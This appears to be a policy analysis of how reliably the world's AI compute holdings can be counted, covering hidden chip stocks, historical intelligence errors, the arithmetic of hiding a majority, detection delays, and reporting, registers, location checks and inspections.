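A government would have to hide far fewer chips to do one forbidden training run than to hold a majority of compute. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^27 operations in two years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth as many operations. Holding a majority at the end of 2025 would have taken 10 million H100e, 500 times as many as the run Parshall describes.

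| | Run of 10^27 operations in two years | Majority line, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 20,000 H100e | 10 million H100e |
| Share of world total | 0.1% | 50% |
| Power | 32 MW | about 11.6 GW |
| Cost of chips, at B200 prices | $0.3 billion | $150 billion |
| Sites needed, at 10 MW each | 4 | about 1,160 |

The 11.6 GW comes from dividing 10 million H100e by 864 H100e per MW, which Epoch AI gives as the ratio for IT power at Stargate Abilene. Judging by the earlier check on CoreWeave's chips, that ratio probably uses the site's total power, including cooling. At Abilene's current ratio of about 1,240 H100e per MW, the IT power would be about 8 GW. Either way, the government would need the equivalent of about ten finished Abilene campuses, all with recent chips. Older chips would need more power for the same compute.

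A stock that large would be very hard to keep secret, even if each site were hard to find. Suppose, for illustration, that each 10 MW site has a 1% chance of being discovered each year, independently of the others. Four sites would have a 96% chance of all staying hidden for the year. For 1,160 sites, the chance would be less than one in 100,000. Finding one site would give other governments good reason to look for more, though it wouldn't reveal the size of the whole stock.

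Money and staff would also leave traces. The chips alone would cost more than the roughly $106 billion that Congress gave all US intelligence programmes for 2024. According to Parshall, every 16 H100s need about one repair visit by a technician each year. At that rate, 10 million H100s would need more than 600,000 visits a year, and other people besides the technicians would know about the sites.

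The chips for a forbidden training run, by contrast, could be hidden within the ordinary uncertainty in the estimates. A million H100e may be unaccounted for, 50 times the 20,000 such a run needs, so nobody can tell from the world total whether somebody has set aside enough chips.

### How wrong have intelligence agencies been before?

If satellites and sales records can't settle the question, governments will rely on intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat ruling out hidden data centres as a separate task from checking the known ones. They would use whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, with satellite images as a supplement. They say it is unclear how well any of the three main methods would work. Earlier attempts to count secret weapons suggest how large the errors can be.

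| What analysts estimated | Estimate at the time | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet intercontinental missiles, 1961 | 500 by 1961 or 1962 (made in 1958), then 10–25 launchers (September 1961) | 4 |
| Soviet nuclear warheads, 1986 | about 33,000 | 40,000–45,000 |
| Soviet highly enriched uranium | about 500 tonnes | more than 1,200 tonnes |
| Main Iraqi nuclear targets, January 1991 | 2 | more than 20 sites |

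In August 1958, US intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". Satellite photographs helped to bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers by September 1961, but the Soviet Union had only four. The early estimate was wrong largely because analysts projected what Soviet industry could build without knowing what it was building. An analyst who estimated Huawei's output from SMIC's full capacity, and ignored the shortage of memory, would make a similar mistake.

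Western estimates of the Soviet nuclear arsenal erred in the opposite direction and were too low. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986, about 12,000 more than Western experts generally believed. Independent researchers later put the peak nearer 40,000, so the true number is still uncertain. Mikhailov also said that there were more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, which is used in many nuclear weapons, when a common Western estimate was about 500 tonnes.

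The uranium error is the most useful one to apply to chips, because the Soviet state made the material in its own plants and published no accounts. China is estimated to have had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If the true figure were 2.4 times as high, it would be 4.8 million. That would be 21% of the world total if none of the extra chips had been counted, or 24% if they had all been counted under other owners. An error of that size would greatly change the view of China's position, but it wouldn't hide a majority.

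Iraq shows how a small programme can escape notice. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the US-led coalition listed two nuclear sites as targets. After the war, UN inspectors found more than 20 sites connected with Iraq's weapons programme. International inspectors had been visiting Iraq for years, but they concentrated on the sites its government had declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that this system repeatedly missed undeclared sites and that Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon despite it. Governments then gave inspectors more power to investigate undeclared sites. Baker found no known major failures under the strongest of the later systems, although that record would not include undiscovered failures.

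The Iraqi error was a factor of ten in the number of sites rather than in their output, so it can't be applied to a quantity of chips. It is a better guide to the danger of one forbidden training run, because a small amount can matter in both cases. A few nuclear weapons are enough to change the military balance, and 20,000 H100e might be enough to break a treaty, whereas a majority of compute requires a very large share of the industry's output.

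AI chips have no signature comparable to the radiation that helps inspectors trace uranium and plutonium. But other differences make chips easier to count than weapons. Private companies make most AI chips for sale and report the revenue to investors, unlike Soviet weapons plants. Large numbers of working chips also draw power continuously, while a warhead in storage doesn't. Chinese-made chips are the closest match to the Soviet case, because the state could control the factories, the buyers and the statistics.

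A hoard of chips also becomes a smaller share of the world's AI compute every year, whereas highly enriched uranium remains usable for many decades. A government that secretly held 10 million H100e at the end of 2025 would have had half the total. If it bought nothing more and the total reached roughly 50 million by the end of 2026, its share would fall to a fifth.

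## How large an error would it take to hide a majority?

Whether an error could hide a majority depends on how far the holder's estimated share is from half, and on the kind of error. If analysts estimate a company's share at 45%, an error of about a million H100e could hide a majority. For Google, whose share they estimate at 25%, the error would have to be at least five times as large.

The calculations here, except those about running chips, use a counted total of 20.2 million H100e for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figure of 20 million is the same total, rounded further.

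### The arithmetic

Let A be the holder's AI compute as analysts have counted it, and T the counted world total. Everyone else has T − A, so the holder has a majority when:

A > T − A

An error that changes every chip count by the same percentage doesn't change the estimated share. If analysts overestimated all their counts by 10%, the holder's estimated share would be 1.1A ÷ 1.1T, which is still A ÷ T.

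Assigning chips to the wrong owner does make a difference. Suppose that x of the chips credited to other owners really belong to the holder. Correcting the mistake adds x to the holder's side and takes x away from the other side, so the holder has a majority when:

A + x > T − A − x, or x > T/2 − A

Now suppose that the assignments are right, but the holder also has u chips that are missing from the count. Adding these doesn't reduce what anyone else has:

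A + u > T − A, or u > T − 2A

To reach a majority, the holder needs twice as many uncounted chips as misassigned ones, because uncounted chips also add to the total. If 8 million of the 20 million counted chips are assigned to it, it needs just over 2 million misassigned chips, since half of 20 million is 10 million. With uncounted chips it needs just over 4 million, since the total rises to 24 million and half of that is 12 million.

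Errors in the rest of the world's count matter as well. Some of the others' chips may not exist, because analysts counted them twice or the owners have scrapped them. Removing w such chips helps the holder as much as finding w uncounted chips of its own. But if the others have v uncounted chips, the holder's true share is lower than it seems. With all four errors together, the holder has a majority when:

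2x + u + w − v > T − 2A

The unit of measurement can also favour some holders over others. If each of the holder's H100e really does k times as much work as each of everyone else's, the holder has a majority when kA > T − A, or k > (T − A) ÷ A.

### Four cases

The table applies these formulas to two real owners, a group of developers, and an imaginary holder. Each of the last three columns gives the error that would be enough on its own to hide a majority.

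| Holder | Counted compute | Counted share | Misassigned chips needed | Uncounted chips needed | Underrating needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million of 20.2 million | 25% | 5.1 million | 10.2 million | 3.0 times |
| China, with a high estimate of smuggling | 2.7 million of 20.2 million | 13% | 7.4 million | 14.8 million | 6.5 times |
| Five leading developers, by use | 6.1 million of 16 million | 38% | 1.9 million | 3.8 million | 1.6 times |
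| Imaginary holder | 9.1 million of 20.2 million | 45% | 1.0 million | 2.0 million | 1.2 times |

Google could not plausibly have had a hidden majority. Even if it had secretly owned all 4.5 million H100e credited to Chinese buyers and unlisted owners, its share would have been 47%. To reach a majority, it would also have needed chips that analysts credit to companies such as Microsoft and Meta. If all 5.1 million extra H100e needed for a majority had come from Nvidia's sales in the first three quarters of 2025, Google would have bought about 85% of the compute Nvidia sold in that time, instead of the estimated 9%. Nvidia's statements about its customers rule that out.

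Uncounted TPUs are no more likely to make up the difference. At the estimated price of the TPUv6e, which gives more compute per dollar than the other versions, 10.2 million H100e would have cost about $45 billion. Broadcom's revenue from all AI chips and related equipment in its 2025 financial year was only about $20 billion.

Smaller errors could still change Google's share a good deal. Suppose that its TPU compute was 36% higher than estimated, matching the increase Epoch AI made in January 2026, and that Google accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in those three quarters. The TPUs would add 1.4 million uncounted H100e, and the Nvidia chips about 400,000 misassigned ones. The combined formula gives 2 × 0.4 million + 1.4 million, or 2.2 million, whereas a majority would require 10.2 million. Google's true share would be about 31%.

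China's 2.7 million H100e consists of 1.1 million from lawful chips and 1.6 million from smuggled ones, the top of Epoch AI's range. The total stays at 20.2 million because it already includes most smuggled chips under other owners. Using the lawful figure of 1.16 million quoted in the chip industry newsletter *Weekly* would raise China's share by 0.3 percentage points. China would need another 14.8 million H100e in uncounted chips to reach half, about 28 times Huawei's estimated output for 2025.

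A newer claim about restricted chips makes little difference. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) put the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 GW. If that means IT power, it would be about 1.0 million H100e if the chips were Hoppers, or 1.9 million if they were Blackwells. The article came out in December 2026, so some of the chips may have arrived in 2026. Even if all 1.9 million H100e had been in China by the end of 2025, China's share would have been 15%.

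The choice of unit matters more for China than for most holders, but not enough to produce a majority. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, because it relies more on slower chips. Counting every chip equally would therefore roughly double the weight of China's chips relative to everyone else's. To make up a majority, they would need 6.5 times their present weight, even with the high estimate of smuggling.

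The five developers are much closer to half, since their share is measured against the 16 million H100e that was probably running. They would need another 1.9 million H100e, which they would have to be using while the estimates attribute it to others. Two possible errors would together come close to that amount. Google DeepMind would add almost a million H100e if its true use were at the top of its 90% interval, and the chips that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could add about 0.8 million. With both, the five would have 49% of running compute, divided among competitors.

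Nobody is known to be near 45%, but SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects them to have half of newly added compute by the end of 2027, and new chips to deliver three to five times as much compute per watt as the previous generation, so that this half would far exceed everything installed before.

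Companies that hold less than half of the older chips can't get a majority of the stock just by taking half of the new ones. Suppose the two companies have 12 million of the 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, and the total grows to 125 million in a year. If they take half of the 75 million added, they will have 49.5 million, or about 40%. To pass half, they would have to take more than half of the new chips for some time, or the older chips would have to go out of use. Before that, their share would be between 40% and 50% for a while, where moderate errors could hide a majority.

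### How known errors would affect a narrow majority

In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted about a million H100e of Oracle's chips twice, which made its world total about 5% too high. Dividing a holder's chips by that total would have turned a true share of 52.5% into 50%, so the error would have hidden any majority smaller than 52.5%.

The 5% in this example is a percentage of the whole world total. An error of 5% in the rest of the world's chips alone is only about half as large. The apparent share would then be:

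apparent share = s ÷ [s + 1.05 × (1 − s)]

This reaches 50% when s is 1.05 ÷ 2.05, so the error would hide only majorities up to 51.2%.

The next table shows how several errors would change the estimated share of a holder that really had exactly half of the compute. Some are mistakes that Epoch AI has corrected. The others are possible gaps in the data. For these, the table assumes the worst case, that all the missing chips belong to this holder.

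| Error | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Analysts count a million H100e of other owners' chips twice | 48% |
| They overestimate Amazon's Trainium2 chips by 740,000 H100e | 48% |
| The holder has all 2.2 million H100e that omitted chip families might add | 45% |
| The holder has a million H100e of untraced chips | 45% |
| Analysts count the holder's chips when they start running, and everyone else's on delivery | 44% |
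| The holder has 1.6 million H100e of smuggled chips that analysts credit to others | 42% |

Epoch AI estimates xAI's holding mainly from data centres that are already running, but it counts most other owners' chips when the maker delivers them. It warns that this difference in timing usually makes its figure for xAI too low. The effect on xAI's share was small because its holding was small. If analysts had treated a much larger holder in the same way at the end of 2025, they would have missed about a fifth of its chips.

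Several errors could occur together. Suppose a holder with a true majority had all 2.2 million H100e from omitted chip families and the million untraced H100e, and analysts also counted a million of other owners' chips twice. Its estimated share would still have been about 38%, well above Google's 25%. An unknown error could be larger than any of these, but it would have to be much larger to reduce a majority to an estimated 25%.

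The amount of compute that must be miscounted to hide a majority also grows with the world total. If that total is 50 million H100e, the rough extrapolation for the end of 2026, a holder with a counted share of 45% would reach half if 2.5 million H100e of its compute had been wrongly assigned to others, or if 5 million had not been counted at all.

### False alarms

Uncounted chips can also make a holder seem to have a majority when it doesn't. If analysts credit it with 10.5 million H100e out of 20.2 million, its apparent share is 52%. But if the rest of the world has more than 0.8 million uncounted H100e, the holder's true share is less than half.

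The omitted chip families alone could cause a false alarm. If they added 2.2 million H100e and none of it belonged to the holder, the true total would be 22.4 million, and a majority would require more than 11.2 million, which is 55% of the counted total. A holder with an estimated share between 50% and 55% might therefore not have a majority.

The United States has 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022, and would still have a majority if the errors were much larger. 何 reports that its share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. Both figures come mainly from customs records, which show where most chips go because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The United States would lose its majority if other countries had uncounted chips equal to 44% of the counted total, or if nearly a third of the chips counted as American were in other countries.

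### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

If the 90% interval for the holder's chips overlaps with the interval for everyone else's, that overlap alone does not show that either could be larger. Epoch AI's warning about correlated errors applies here too, because both estimates depend partly on the same total.

Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia has sold between 10 million and 14 million H100e, and that one company bought 20% to 22% of this total and another bought 17% to 19%. The first company then has between 2.0 million and 3.1 million H100e, and the second has between 1.7 million and 2.7 million. These ranges overlap, but the first company has more whatever Nvidia's total is. The second could have 2.7 million only if Nvidia sold about 14 million, and then the first would have at least 2.8 million.

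A majority can be certain even when the total is not. If one holder has exactly 52% of a total somewhere between 17 million and 24 million H100e, it has between 8.8 million and 12.5 million, and the others have between 8.2 million and 11.5 million. Because these ranges overlap, someone who saw only them might doubt the majority, although the holder has more than the others combined whatever the total is. The same overlap could make a holder with 48% seem to have a chance of a majority when it has none.

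An analyst can avoid the problem by calculating the holder's share in each round of the simulation. The holder's chips and the world total then come from the same random draws, so an error they have in common cancels. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results give an interval for the share.

The intervals for OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute use at the end of 2025 overlap a good deal. If the two estimates were independent and log-normal, there would be about an 8% chance that Anthropic used more. But Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind. That confidence is hard to justify from the intervals alone. It would make more sense if the estimates had errors in common or Epoch AI had other evidence about which company used more.

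Whether the interval for the five developers' combined share includes a majority depends on how correlated the errors in their individual estimates are. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the upper end for the group is the sum of the individual upper ends, which is 8.8 million H100e, or 55% of running compute. If the errors are independent, it is 47%, because all five estimates are very unlikely to be that far too low at once.

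Some errors probably push the estimates for several companies in the same direction. Epoch AI converts electrical power into compute for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so an error in the power use of a common chip would affect both. Other errors probably offset one another. If Anthropic rents more of Google's TPUs than analysts think, fewer are left for DeepMind, and the companies' combined total may hardly change.

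### How precise is an estimate of 50%?

Even without a large mistake, ordinary uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether a holder with close to half of the compute has a majority. The following example is illustrative, because nobody has measured how large these errors are.

Suppose that the estimates of the holder's compute, A, and of everyone else's, R, each have a standard error of 10%. This means that each estimate has about a two-thirds chance of being within 10% of the truth. Suppose also that the two errors are independent and log-normal. The standard error of the logarithm of A ÷ R is then:

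√(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.141

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, or about 0.233. If the central estimate has A equal to R, the interval for A ÷ R runs from e^−0.233 to e^0.233, or from 0.79 to 1.26. The holder's share is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio, so an estimated share of 50% has a 90% interval from 0.79 ÷ 1.79 to 1.26 ÷ 2.26, or about 44% to 56%.

The interval changes if the errors are not independent. In the table below, a correlation of 1 means both estimates are always wrong by the same percentage in the same direction, and −1 means they are always wrong in opposite directions.

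| Correlation between the errors | 90% interval for an estimate of 50% | Chance that a holder estimated at 45% has a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | exactly 50% | none |
| 0.5 | 46–54% | 2% |
| 0 | 44–56% | 8% |
| −0.5 | 43–57% | 12% |
| −1 | 42–58% | 16% |

With independent errors, the chance that a holder estimated at 40% actually has a majority falls to about 0.2%. For Google, estimated at 25%, the chance is practically zero, but that figure shouldn't be taken literally because the model leaves out some mistakes, such as missing a secret factory. For a holder so far from half, such mistakes are far more likely to matter than the errors the model includes.

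The assumption of 10% may also be optimistic. If the upper bounds for both A and R were twice the lower bounds, as they are for most of the intervals in Epoch AI's sales data, an estimate of 50% would have an interval of 38% to 62%, assuming independent errors. But most of Epoch's intervals are for individual chip models and quarters. The uncertainty in a large total should be smaller because some of the errors offset one another.

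### Real errors are less tidy

In practice, the errors in these estimates are often related. When analysts assign a chip to the wrong owner, one company's estimate is too high and another's is too low by the same amount, as in the rows with negative correlations. Such errors are especially likely among Nvidia's largest customers, because analysts know more about their combined purchases than about each company's.

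An error in Nvidia's total sales shifts the estimates of most owners' compute in the same direction, but not equally. Suppose Nvidia's chips are estimated to make up 14 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e, including about a million of Google's 5 million, and the true Nvidia figure is 10% lower. The world total falls by 1.4 million and Google's holding by only 0.1 million, so Google's share rises from 25% to 26%. A company that owned only Nvidia chips would have a slightly smaller share than estimated.

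Some errors affect the estimated holding of just one company. When Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips, Amazon's estimated holding fell and every other owner's estimated share rose a little. Epoch AI says it is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Trainium estimates. The margin of error in a majority holder's estimated share would therefore depend on which chips it had.

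Many of the errors are also more likely to go in one direction. Including chip families that Epoch AI leaves out can only raise the world total, and subtracting scrapped chips can only lower it. A secret stock can't be smaller than zero, so allowing for one can only raise the estimate of its holder's share.

The range of the smuggling estimate is also lopsided. Using its low end instead of the central figure would lower China's share by about two percentage points, while using its high end would raise it by almost five.

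## How long could a majority go unnoticed, and what would shorten the delay?

A holder whose share is rising could have a majority for months before outsiders could be confident of it. Analysts need time to collect and publish the data. Even an up-to-date estimate has errors that make it hard to tell a share just above half from one just below, so outsiders would also have to wait for the share to rise further. For a holder gaining quickly on everyone else, the two delays would total roughly ten months.

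### From a sale to a published share

Nvidia often books the revenue for a chip before a server maker has built it into a machine and shipped it to the buyer, who may then need weeks or months to install it. Nvidia publishes its results about a month after each quarter ends, and analysts then have to divide the sales among the buyers. Epoch AI published its ownership figures for the end of 2025 more than three months later, on 6 April 2026. Its estimates of how much compute the leading developers were using at the end of 2025 came out in September.

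Counting chips on delivery to the server maker overstates a fast-growing buyer's share. Suppose a company and the rest of the world have each bought 10 million H100e, but server makers still hold 1.5 million of the company's chips and 0.5 million of everyone else's. The company's counted share is 50%, but it has 47% of the chips that have reached their buyers. Epoch AI warns that it may overestimate the hyperscalers' purchases in a given quarter for this reason.

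Installation delays have a similar effect on estimates of usable compute. At the end of 2025, about 8% of CoreWeave's H100e was waiting for power. Owners have a strong reason to keep this delay short, because a chip costs $30,000 or more and earns nothing in storage. If analysts count one holder's chips only when they start running, as they do for xAI, but count other holders' chips earlier, that one holder looks too small instead.

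Unsold inventory makes nearly every owner's share look slightly too large, because the world total leaves it out. Nvidia's $21 billion inventory at the end of 2025 was worth about 30% of its recent quarterly sales. Nvidia sold about 2.5 million H100e in the quarter to October, so the inventory might have amounted to 0.75 million H100e. This estimate is rough because some of the inventory was unfinished and companies value inventory at cost rather than at sale price. Including the inventory would lower Google's share by about one percentage point.

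Publication delays cause figures to understate a rising holder's share. If the ratio of a holder's compute to everyone else's grows 1.5-fold a year, the holder's share rises by almost one percentage point a month when it is near 50%. Figures three months old would understate that share by about 2.5 points, and figures nine months old by about 7.5.

Some information is available before the chips arrive. Broadcom told investors in December 2025 about Anthropic's orders for TPUs, and Epoch AI thinks few or none of the chips had been delivered by then. CoreWeave has told investors to expect about 1.7 GW of capacity by the end of 2026, twice what it had a year earlier. But orders are less reliable than deliveries. Buyers cancelled or postponed some Blackwell orders when the racks overheated.

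### How long certainty takes

The time needed for certainty depends on how fast the holder is growing and how accurate the estimates are. Let G be the factor by which the ratio of the holder's compute to everyone else's grows each year, and σ the standard error of the logarithm of that ratio. The logarithm is zero when the holder passes half, and t years later it is t × ln G. If the estimate is on target, analysts can be 95% confident of a majority once the logarithm is 1.645 standard errors above zero, so:

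t = 1.645 × σ ÷ ln G

If the estimates of the holder's compute and of everyone else's each have an independent error of 10%, σ is about 0.14. With G at 1.5, t is 0.23 ÷ 0.405, or 0.57 years, so about seven months would pass between the true crossing and 95% confidence that the holder has a majority, not counting any publication delay.

| Growth of the ratio per year | Time from crossing to 95% confidence | With three months for publication | True share on publication |
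|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 29 months | 32 months | 56% |
| 1.2-fold | 15 months | 18 months | 57% |
| 1.5-fold | 7 months | 10 months | 58% |
| 2-fold | 4 months | 7 months | 60% |
| 3-fold | 2.5 months | 5.5 months | 62% |

The five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% to 71% in just under two years, so the ratio of their compute to everyone else's grew about 1.2-fold a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic both quadruple their compute in 2026 and the world total reaches 50 million H100e, the ratio of their combined compute to everyone else's would grow about 1.8-fold that year. Growth of 1.5-fold a year is therefore fast but believable.

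A holder whose share of compute grew slowly could have a majority for more than two years before analysts were confident of it, although the majority would be narrow for most of that time. If the share levelled off at 54%, analysts without better data would never be more than about 87% confident that the holder had a majority.

The times in the table are for a typical case. If the estimated ratio were one standard error too low, the seven months would become eleven, and if it were one standard error too high, less than three. New quarterly figures wouldn't shorten the delay much, because analysts would probably repeat the same mistakes about prices and customers. The calculation assumes gradual growth, but a rental contract or a government order could change who controls the chips very quickly.

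### Choosing an alarm level

A government that waits for 95% confidence will act late. If it acts on a lower estimate, it will investigate more holders that don't have a majority. The table compares three levels at which a regulator might demand a holder's chip records. The timing is for a ratio growing 1.5-fold a year and figures published after three months.

| Estimated share that triggers an investigation | Typical timing | Chance of a false alarm if the true share is 42% | Chance of no alarm if the true share is exactly 50% |
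|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3 months before the crossing | 19% | 8% |
| 50% | 3 months after | 1% | 50% |
| 56% | 10 months after | almost none | 95% |

If a company's true share stays at 42% and the alarm level is 45%, each estimate has about a one in five chance of triggering an investigation. If the errors in four quarterly estimates were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year would be 57%. Errors tend to persist from quarter to quarter, so the real chance would be lower, but the regulator could keep investigating the same company because of the same mistake.

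The right alarm level depends on how much harm each error would do. If nothing else is known, a holder estimated at 45% has about an 8% chance of having a majority. An alarm at that level makes sense if missing a real majority would do at least twelve times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation. A request for confidential chip records could easily meet that condition. Forcing a company to sell its chips probably wouldn't, so it would be sensible to request records at 45% and require much better evidence for anything more drastic.

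### Compulsory reporting

Under President Biden's 2023 order, the United States briefly required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. A bill introduced in Congress during Biden's term used the same figure to define a "covered data center". In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No general federal duty to report chip holdings is known to have replaced the order.

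The main bills now before Congress regulate AI models and their developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them and mentions no duty to report chip holdings in any. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", which include compute. CAISI could hardly enforce a limit on compute without asking how much a company uses. But most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes requirements for safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, but not a count of chips.

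Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The licensing authority might want to know how much compute went into the model, but that is only a small part of the developer's total compute.

The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would create a register of AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes the version introduced in July, which she has since revised. That version applied to companies that had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A cloud company could own half of the world's chips and stay off the register if it never trained such a model. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on LessWrong, companies on the register would have to disclose their ultimate owners. That would help identify who controls a developer,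 but not how many chips it has.

State laws have the same gap. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to model developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that provide compute, but it never became law.

Disclosure of electricity use has more support. In July 2026 the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) proposed that data centre operators be "fully transparent" about their energy and water needs. The European Union already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their energy use. These figures would improve power-based estimates, but they don't identify the chips or their owners.

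A duty to report chips would shorten the delay more, even if only the United States adopted it. Suppose a holder has half of the world's AI compute, all of it in the United States, and other American sites have another 22%. If every owner reported accurately, only the remaining 28%, located abroad, would be uncertain. That is 56% of everyone else's compute, so a 10% error in the foreign figure would make the total for everyone else wrong by 5.6% (σ = 0.056). The wait for 95% confidence would then fall from seven months to less than three, or to about five and a half if the foreign error were 20%. Requiring reports within a month of each quarter's end could also cut the publication delay by up to two months.

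A rule based on the size of each cluster would still miss owners with many smaller sites. Under the 2023 threshold, a company could have left 10 million H100e unreported by spreading them over just over 200 sites. A rule based on a company's total holdings would close that gap. It would also need to cover rented chips, since otherwise a developer could use a majority of the world's compute and report almost none of it.

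Regulators can collect data without publishing all of it, which matters because companies would object that their chip counts are trade secrets. Brokers in US futures markets report large traders' positions to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission every day, and the commission publishes weekly totals for groups of traders without naming them. A compute regulator could publish only the world total and the largest share. Governments would probably still exempt their own classified computers, so the size of undisclosed stocks would remain uncertain.

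Reporting should cost large owners little, because they already have to track their equipment for their accounts. A high reporting threshold would exempt universities and small businesses.

Any such rule would need to be in force before a holder approached half. If Google's compute grew 1.5-fold a year relative to everyone else's from the end of 2025, its share would rise from 25% to 45% by about March 2028 and pass half about six months later. Google isn't known to be growing that fast, but if it were, and Congress passed a reporting law in early 2027 that took effect 18 months later, the first reports would arrive after Google had reached 45% and only shortly before it passed half.

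### A register of chips

A chip register would record the owner of every chip by serial number and require a new entry whenever the chip changed hands. Analysts would no longer have to infer each buyer's purchases from Nvidia's revenue. The register would also prevent double counting and identify the owners of most chips now listed under "Other".

A register of new chips could become useful quickly, because the stock of chips is growing fast. If the world total rises from 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 125 million a year later, a register that covered every new chip from January 2027 would include 60% of the total by the end of that year. After another year of the same growth, it would include 84%. Actual coverage would be lower, because a register run by the United States and its allies would probably leave out chips made in China. On ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese-made chips were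 less than 5% of the world total at the end of 2025.

A register would also provide evidence in disputes that now depend on the seller's word. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned Jensen Huang about his claim that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips it shipped to Megaspeed. If a register had existed, investigators could have compared its entries with the serial numbers at Megaspeed's sites.

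The main security objection is that a list of chip locations would help spies, thieves and saboteurs. But measuring shares requires knowing only each chip's owner and country, and Epoch AI already publishes the locations of dozens of the largest sites. A more serious concern is that the register would make it easier for a government to take control of private compute, because officials would know who had every chip. An independent statistical agency could hold the records under strict limits on their use, but a government might change the law in a crisis.

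Even a complete register would leave it unclear who controls some chips. An investment company might own chips that a developer controls under a lease, as in the plan for Colossus 2. The register would need to include long leases to be a good guide to control.

### Checking where chips are

Location checks would test whether chips are where their owners say they are. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, treats them as a tool for enforcing export controls. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other machine has. The time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

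maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 500 km each way, so the chip can't be in mainland China. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. But smugglers can disconnect a chip, and investigators can't tell whether a chip that doesn't reply was smuggled, switched off or broken.

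The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, could require such checks. In November 2026 Congress was still considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for covered chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism could be a location signal, but periodic audits or inventories would also qualify. The requirement would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

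The chip industry has questioned whether tracking would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. They didn't put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for confirmation.

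Foreign customers may also fear that a tracking feature could let the American government spy on them or disable their chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20 for this reason, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. A location check doesn't need access to a customer's data or the power to switch a chip off, but customers would still have to trust the software unless outside experts could examine it.

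The Act would do little to help measure a majority, because it covers only chips outside the United States, and most of the world's AI compute is inside the country. It would mainly help with estimates of smuggling. Location checks also don't identify the user, so a chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if a company in Beijing was renting it.

### Inspecting declared sites

Reports and registers are only as accurate as the information that owners provide, so inspectors would need to check some of it. They wouldn't have to count every chip. Suppose that an owner declares a building the size of one at Stargate Abilene, with about 690 racks of Nvidia chips, but that a tenth of the racks don't match the declaration. If inspectors choose n racks at random, then:

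chance of finding at least one mismatch = 1 − 0.9^n

A sample of 29 racks, or about 4% of the building, gives a 95% chance of detecting the discrepancy. Smaller discrepancies would require a larger sample but would matter less. An owner of 10 million H100e that concealed 1% would be hiding only 100,000.

Rehman points out that the Chip Security Act provides for "periodic" audits and doesn't require surprise visits, so an owner could move equipment before the inspectors arrived. The equipment may also be fake, like the dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case. Inspectors could guard against this by choosing which racks to check on the day of the visit and having the chips in them sign a message with their secret keys, which a dummy couldn't do.

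Companies would worry about inspectors seeing customers' data or the design of their systems, but inspectors need only the serial numbers and the signed replies to confirm a chip count. To learn who decides what the chips run, they would also need to see the rental contracts. Random visits would be inexpensive compared with the billions of dollars spent on a large site, but finding undeclared sites would take other kinds of investigation.
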